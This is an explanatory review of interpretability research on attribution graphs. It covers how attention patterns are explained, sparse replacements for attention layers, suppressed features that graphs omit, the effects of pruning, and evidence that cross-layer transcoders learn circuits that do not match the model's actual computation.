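Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the attribution graph to decide which scores to expand. They start with an important edge, find the heads that carried it, and list the largest query–key pairs for those heads. The contribution of one head to an edge, which they call its head loading, is

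aₛ·aₜ·(vₜ·(W·vₛ))·Aₜₛ

where aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the source and target features, vₛ and vₜ are their directions, W is the head's OV circuit, and Aₜₛ is its attention weight from the target position to the source position.

This calculation is impractical when the features are many layers apart, because information can pass through many different chains of heads. If there are five layers of 12 heads and a signal can also skip any layer, there are 13⁵ (about 371,000) possible chains, before counting the positions they pass through.

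Kamath and colleagues train SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers, so several heads can carry an edge in parallel but no edge passes through a chain of them. However, these graphs no longer use transcoders to bridge the MLP layers. Effects through those layers are nonlinear again, so an explanation may apply only to prompts very similar to the one studied. They also tried two designs that kept the transcoders, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

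### What the heads were matching

On the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues found two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads match "first name" features on the query side with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. These heads copy the title information to the "Sally" token, which marks it as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, and copy "Sally" forward.

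To test the second step, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key side of the relevant heads but left the OV circuits unchanged. The heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it, but Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead. Getting this result required altering 3–10% of the model's heads. The researchers suspect that when one head stops attending, others in later layers compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

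The multiple-choice results support the guess that the heads attend to correct-answer features. They do so in any context, because these features interact with the constant on the query side, but they attend more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Steering experiments that suppressed the features on option B and added them to another option supported this account.

Explaining the attention pattern shows how the model used its knowledge of the right option, but only partly how it got that knowledge. The correct-answer features seem to come from features for 1945 and for the end of World War II, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

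The clearest case for including attention comes from a question that Kamath and colleagues hadn't studied before. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, important inputs came from features on "banana". These differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers.

What the researchers call concordance heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit together, and discordance heads do so when they don't. A graph that adds up all the heads would hide which ones carried the information. When the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

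The same heads seem to check sums. When Haiku judges whether 18 + 5 = 23, the heads match a feature for numbers separated by 5 with the "5" in the question. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one given. Someone who saw only the output could easily have assumed that it does, since that is the more obvious way to check an answer.

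### Scores compete with one another

An attention weight depends on how a position's score compares with the scores at other positions. With only two positions, a score of 4 gives a weight of 0.95 if the other score is 1, but 0.5 if the other score is also 4. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the weights, so a pair of features can contribute a lot to a score without affecting the attention pattern. To explain why a head attended more to "Sally" than to "sad", researchers need to know which pairs of features raised the score for "Sally" more than the score for "sad".

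Kamath and colleagues calculate both positive and negative contributions for every position. They don't yet have an automatic way to find the positions where a negative contribution mattered, so a researcher has to look for them.

Their account of induction also leaves out position. If a story mentions several people with titles, each name should attend to the title just before it, but features for "first name" and "title" can't determine which title that is. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. This rotation affects the attention scores but doesn't appear in the residual stream.

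### Computation spread over several heads

Expanding one head's score can mislead if the head is only part of a mechanism. An operation may be spread over several heads, each of which may also take part in other operations. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with concepts that share neurons.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found preliminary evidence that an 18-layer model spreads some attention computations across several heads. They used multitoken transcoders, in which each feature reads from one position and writes to another using its own weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the transcoder typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

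Operations may also span several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the heads of layers 4 and 10 together and compared it with a separate SAE for each layer. The joint SAE needed about half as many active features for the same error. Analyzing one layer at a time could therefore miss part of an operation.

Multitoken transcoders describe what information attention heads move and where it goes, but they use the original heads' attention patterns without explaining them. Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain the patterns with paired features, where each query-side feature interacts with only one key-side feature. This would reduce 10,000 possible pairs to 100. In their simplest version, they struggled to bring the error in the attention pattern below about 25% with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what the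 method captured, and adding more features didn't help. They suspect that one direction on each side isn't enough to describe what a head matches.

### Sparse replacements for attention layers

A more ambitious approach is to replace the attention layer altogether, as transcoders replace MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Lorsa. The replacement for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 32,000 small heads instead of 32 large ones, with only 128 active at each token. Each small head reads a single direction from earlier positions and writes a single direction to the current one. Training makes their combined output match the original layer's.

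For example, on the prompt "36+62=", three of the small heads share the task of moving information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found that about 25% of the small heads corresponded to work spread over several original heads. The small heads scored about as well as SAE features on an automated interpretability test, with higher scores in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower scores in 3, and no significant difference in the rest.

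Lorsa simplifies what heads copy more than where they attend. Shrinking the QK circuits hurt accuracy, so He and colleagues kept them at full size and made groups of small heads share them. In a Llama layer, 32,000 Lorsa heads share 256 QK circuits. The loss of accuracy from smaller circuits fits the difficulty Jermyn and colleagues had with single directions, and suggests that where a head attends often depends on several features at once.

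Lorsa also leaves errors, which tend to occur on the same tokens as the errors of SAEs trained on the same layer. Most of the small heads are never active. In early attempts, He and colleagues failed to find small heads that work together across layers, as the two steps of induction require.

Lorsa's developers have since combined it with transcoders in what they call complete replacement models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can generate graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs have separate nodes for MLP features and attention units. Selecting an attention unit shows the query–key pairs that contributed most to its score, along with each feature's total contribution over all its partners. With 100 features on each side, there are 200 totals instead of 10,000 pairs, but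 the totals don't show which features were paired.

These graphs therefore cover both what information attention moved and why, on an open model. The announcement gives no completeness or replacement scores, so it isn't clear how much the graphs explain. Replacing the attention layers adds a second source of reconstruction error, so the scores could well be lower than for graphs that keep the original attention.

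### Training the model to attend to less

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues changed the model rather than the description of it. They continued training existing models with a penalty on the number of connections between tokens, while keeping the prediction loss close to its original value. A learned gate either leaves each attention weight at its usual value or sets it to exactly zero. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 originally. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with 2.25 originally.

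They then trained CLTs on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2, with replacement scores above 80%, and measured how many parts of the attention layers carried each edge. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions to account for 90% of an edge. Analysing a graph took minutes instead of hours because the closed gates contribute nothing.

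On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Draye and colleagues could then trace what those five heads matched. Features for both "opposite" and "large" shaped the keys, and features for bracketed tokens shaped the queries. Kamath and colleagues gave Haiku a French version of this question and found that "opposite" features acted on the query side. Suppressing those features made the model give synonyms of "small".

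However, the simpler explanation applies to the retrained model. Similar prediction loss doesn't show that the original GPT-2 reaches its answer the same way, and the original's forty heads may include mechanisms that the extra training removed. The method is more useful if developers deploy the sparse model itself. Draye and colleagues only partly tested that possibility, since training a CLT for OLMo-7B was too expensive and all their feature graphs come from GPT-2.

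## Suppressed features, pruned nodes and merged steps

An attribution graph with no error nodes and fully explained attention patterns could still misrepresent a computation. It has nodes only for active features, so it leaves out features the model suppressed. Researchers also remove most nodes to make the graph readable. And a cross-layer transcoder can merge several steps into one, so a real step can disappear without causing reconstruction error.

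### The silent "can't answer" features

When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it apologises and says it can't find a record of that person. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. These are on by default because features for any conversation between a user and an assistant activate them, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. Michael Jordan's name activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features.

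Haiku therefore outputs "Basketball" partly because an apology was suppressed, but a standard graph of that answer wouldn't show the suppression. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +5 from the assistant features and −7 from the known-answer features. The total is −2, which is below the threshold, so the feature's strength is zero. Each outgoing edge is the feature's strength multiplied by a weight, so those edges are zero too. The graph omits the feature, along with the −7 input that kept it inactive. The completeness score doesn't fall, because an inactive feature isn't a reconstruction error.

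Graphs show inhibition unless it suppresses a feature completely. In the 18-layer model's graph for a similar prompt about Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues found negative edges from basketball features to the output "football". Haiku also has a feature that lowers the score for "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely next word, and this feature appears in the graph because it is active. If the known-answer features had contributed −3 instead of −7, the "can't answer" feature would have kept a strength of 2 and appeared as well.

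### Comparing prompts

Researchers can add a silent feature to a graph, since its inputs still have a definite sum. Choosing which one to add is hard because the CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, and almost all of them are silent on any given prompt. Lindsey and colleagues paired prompts about known and unknown names and looked only at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. The "can't answer" features were active for Batkin but weak or silent for Jordan. The researchers then traced what was acting on those features in the Jordan prompt.

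This comparison worked because the researchers already suspected that familiarity mattered. If they had compared Jordan with another famous athlete, the "can't answer" features would have been inactive on both prompts and the search would have missed them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a prior guess sacrifices one of the main advantages of attribution graphs, that researchers can explore them without a hypothesis.

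Interventions mostly supported the explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named an apparently random sport, and in one case chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt didn't make Haiku refuse, and interesting effects generally required setting features far above their normal values. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

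The same features help explain one of Haiku's errors. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, probably because the name was familiar. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku refused to answer. Explaining the hallucination therefore requires explaining why the "can't answer" features weren't active when they should have been.

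*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies models that researchers have injected with a concept, and uses runs without an injection as a control. It describes "gate" features, associated with text that leads up to a "no", that are active in the control runs. Injecting a concept suppresses these features and the model's responses become more assertive, but a graph of the injected run alone would leave the gate features out.

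Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching without a hypothesis by ablating each active feature in turn and checking which inactive features become active. This would find the "can't answer" feature in the example above. It would fail if two separate features each contributed −7, because removing either one would leave a total of −2.

Another option is to look for suppression in the transcoder's weights, which don't depend on the prompt. If V is the weight from feature i to feature j, a strongly negative V might indicate that i suppresses j. However, many large weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by calculating

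V × (average of aᵢaⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the two features' strengths. If feature i always silences feature j, then aᵢaⱼ is always zero, and the filter gives their connection a value of zero. It therefore removes the most effective suppressors along with the meaningless weights. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's report lists finding important suppressive edges as an open problem.

### What researchers prune

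Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their total influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of it. They then prune the edges in a similar way, keeping about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges.

The threshold makes a large difference. These are the results for one prompt, which asks for an invented acronym:

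| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing 99 nodes, from 236 to 137, lowers completeness by 0.04. Removing only 28 nodes, from 55 to 27, lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node.

Pruning removes nodes to keep the graph readable, and a researcher can restore them by raising the threshold. The restored features have inputs and can have labels. Raising the threshold doesn't explain error nodes, which have no inputs in any version of the graph, or recover suppressed features, which were never in it.

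The scores for a pruned graph don't separate the effect of pruning from reconstruction error, because researchers count a removed feature's output as part of the error at the same layer and position. On the acronym prompt, the default graph has a completeness score of 0.70, which is 0.30 short of full completeness. Keeping more nodes raises the score to 0.87, so at least 0.17 of the gap comes from pruning.

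Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath recommend relying more on pruning and less on training to keep a graph simple. For the best replacement score at a given graph size, they suggest training a transcoder with roughly 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph needs, then pruning the extra ones. Researchers can also restore a pruned feature later, which they can't do with a feature the transcoder never learned.

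Researchers simplify pruned graphs further before publishing them as diagrams. They group similar features and leave out those they consider boring, such as ones that only indicate that a prompt is about maths. The model's answer depends on these features, but they don't explain why it gives one number rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the output these diagrams account for, so a pruned graph's completeness score doesn't apply to the diagram drawn from it.

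### Copenhagen and Denmark

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) also simplify graphs by merging steps. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, probably because the residual stream tends to grow and older information would otherwise become relatively faint. With per-layer transcoders, each round of amplification needs its own feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. In the CLT's graph, Copenhagen features in layer 1 write directly to all later layers, so the path collapses.

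In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another through the following layers. The CLT's graph shows none of these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if they also occur in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful, meaning that it produces the right values in a different way from the model.

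A graph's scores don't reveal this kind of mistake. Suppose one layer of a model computes B = 2A, and a later layer computes C = 3B. A single CLT feature that reads A can write 2A at the first of these layers and 6A at the second. Both values are exactly right on every input, so there are no errors and the completeness and replacement scores are both 1. But if a researcher sets B to zero in the original model, C also becomes zero, while the graph predicts that C stays at 6A.

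Olah gives a reason to think that transcoders can't differ too much from the model's mechanism. A transcoder has to match the model after every step, and two sorting programs whose memory matched after every step would probably be using the same algorithm. This argument is less reassuring for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which has to produce the right values at each layer but can calculate the values for several layers at once from an early layer.

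### A network with a known mechanism

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether exactly one of a and b is positive and exactly one of c and d is positive. Its first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

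Either e or f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 if they match. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly but used no features in the second. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A per-layer transcoder also reconstructed the network perfectly, but its second-layer feature read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

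The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because it depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The joined vector has length √4 = 2, so with c = 1 the penalty is tanh(2) ≈ 0.96. Four separate features that each wrote one of these vectors would have a total penalty of 4 × tanh(1) ≈ 3.05. Once an early feature is active, having it also write the outputs of later features adds little to the penalty.

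A commenter on the researchers' post argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions, and asked for inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong output, such as values other than +1 and −1. The researchers replied that two different mechanisms could agree even on unfamiliar inputs, so faithfulness requires more than matching outputs. The two concerns largely coincide for someone who uses a graph to predict the effects of interventions, because the predictions differ when the intervention is on a skipped step.

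### Evidence from language models

It's harder to show that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) skip steps in language models, where nobody knows the true mechanism. In GPT-2, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number of active features in every layer. In CLT graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the output came from the first two layers.

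Other CLTs don't show this concentration. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT, trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, used more features in the middle layers, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's report describes CLTs whose feature counts generally rise until the last few layers. The bias towards early layers may therefore depend on how researchers train the CLT.

The researchers also compared graphs for the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, features for words about selling combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs, so general knowledge of grammar contributes to the memorised answer. In the CLT graph, the main features connect almost directly to the input tokens, which suggests pure memorisation.

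The verb features seem general. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. This favours the per-layer account, but a direction that promotes present-tense verbs could have this effect even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. The researchers accept that the CLT could be right about this passage and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoder.

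Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two open CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections don't match the original computation. But a feature that correctly described computation spread across neurons in several layers would also not resemble any single neuron, so the correlation alone doesn't establish a mismatch.

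The researchers who built the small network suggest penalising each layer's output vector separately, so that a feature writing to four layers would incur about the same penalty as four features writing to one layer each. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how features were distributed across layers, and found training harder to calibrate. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

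### Testing graphs against the original model

Matching outputs can't establish a mechanism, as Šekrst and Geld also argue, so researchers test graphs by intervening on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested the connections in graphs for 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph, measured how much the later features changed in the original model, and compared these changes with the predicted influence. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the predicted and measured effects were in the same order. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence and no measured effect, or the reverse.

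This is a good result, but it overstates how well graphs predict unknown effects. The researchers imposed each ablation on three layers at once and kept attention fixed, which makes some direct effects almost certain to match. Effects that pass through other features are the real test of the graph, but the 0.72 combines both kinds. The researchers also measured each change as a share of the later feature's original strength. An inactive feature has an original strength of zero, so this measure can't capture the effect of releasing it from suppression.

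In a broader test, the researchers made the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model, then compared their responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew with each subsequent layer. The direction of the replacement model's response drifted gradually, but its size could become very inaccurate, perhaps because that model holds its normalisation fixed.

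Larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the direction of an intervention's effects and considerably worse at predicting their size, even though they reconstruct activations better and produce more complete graphs. Improving a graph's score can therefore make its predictions about interventions less accurate. Per-layer transcoders predicted direction about as well as CLTs. Their squared error was lower one layer after the intervention but grew slightly faster in later layers.

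The interventions in the published case studies usually work, but they are a lenient test of the graph. Researchers typically change a whole group of features and check only whether the effects go in the expected direction. They also try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. A graph could pass these tests and still be wrong about individual features or the steps between them.

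Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of Jacobians is stricter because it covers small changes to the input in every direction. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original MLP had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Without the features that resemble single neurons, the similarity was about 0.05.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also found that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that transcoders preserve a model's function. The paper trains transcoders with an extra term that helps their outputs work with the model's later layers. Without that term, the reconstruction error stayed very low, but the model's predictions got worse when the transcoders replaced its layers, especially the last several.

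A successful intervention may not confirm the mechanism behind it. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" are active on the line break before the second line. Changing those features affected the final word only when the change was made at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reproduced this pattern in smaller open models, but none of its probes found features for planned words at the line break. The paper also warns that steering can look successful simply because the injected word appears in the output. The smaller models may plan in a way that the probes and transcoders can't detect, or the pattern may have a different cause.

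### How often graphs are useful

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify precisely. The estimate depends on their own judgement, their choice of prompts, and the CLT they had in March 2025, before they could trace how attention patterns form. The published case studies come from the successes, and even these studies describe only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

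The estimate also doesn't measure accuracy. Each of the two graphs for the MIT licence offers a clear explanation, and a researcher who saw only one might well have been satisfied, but the explanations conflict. An unsuccessful graph also doesn't show that a mechanism is absent. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether Haiku didn't plan the other half or the CLT missed the plans. They apply the same reasoning to safety audits, where finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence that it was safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed a problem.
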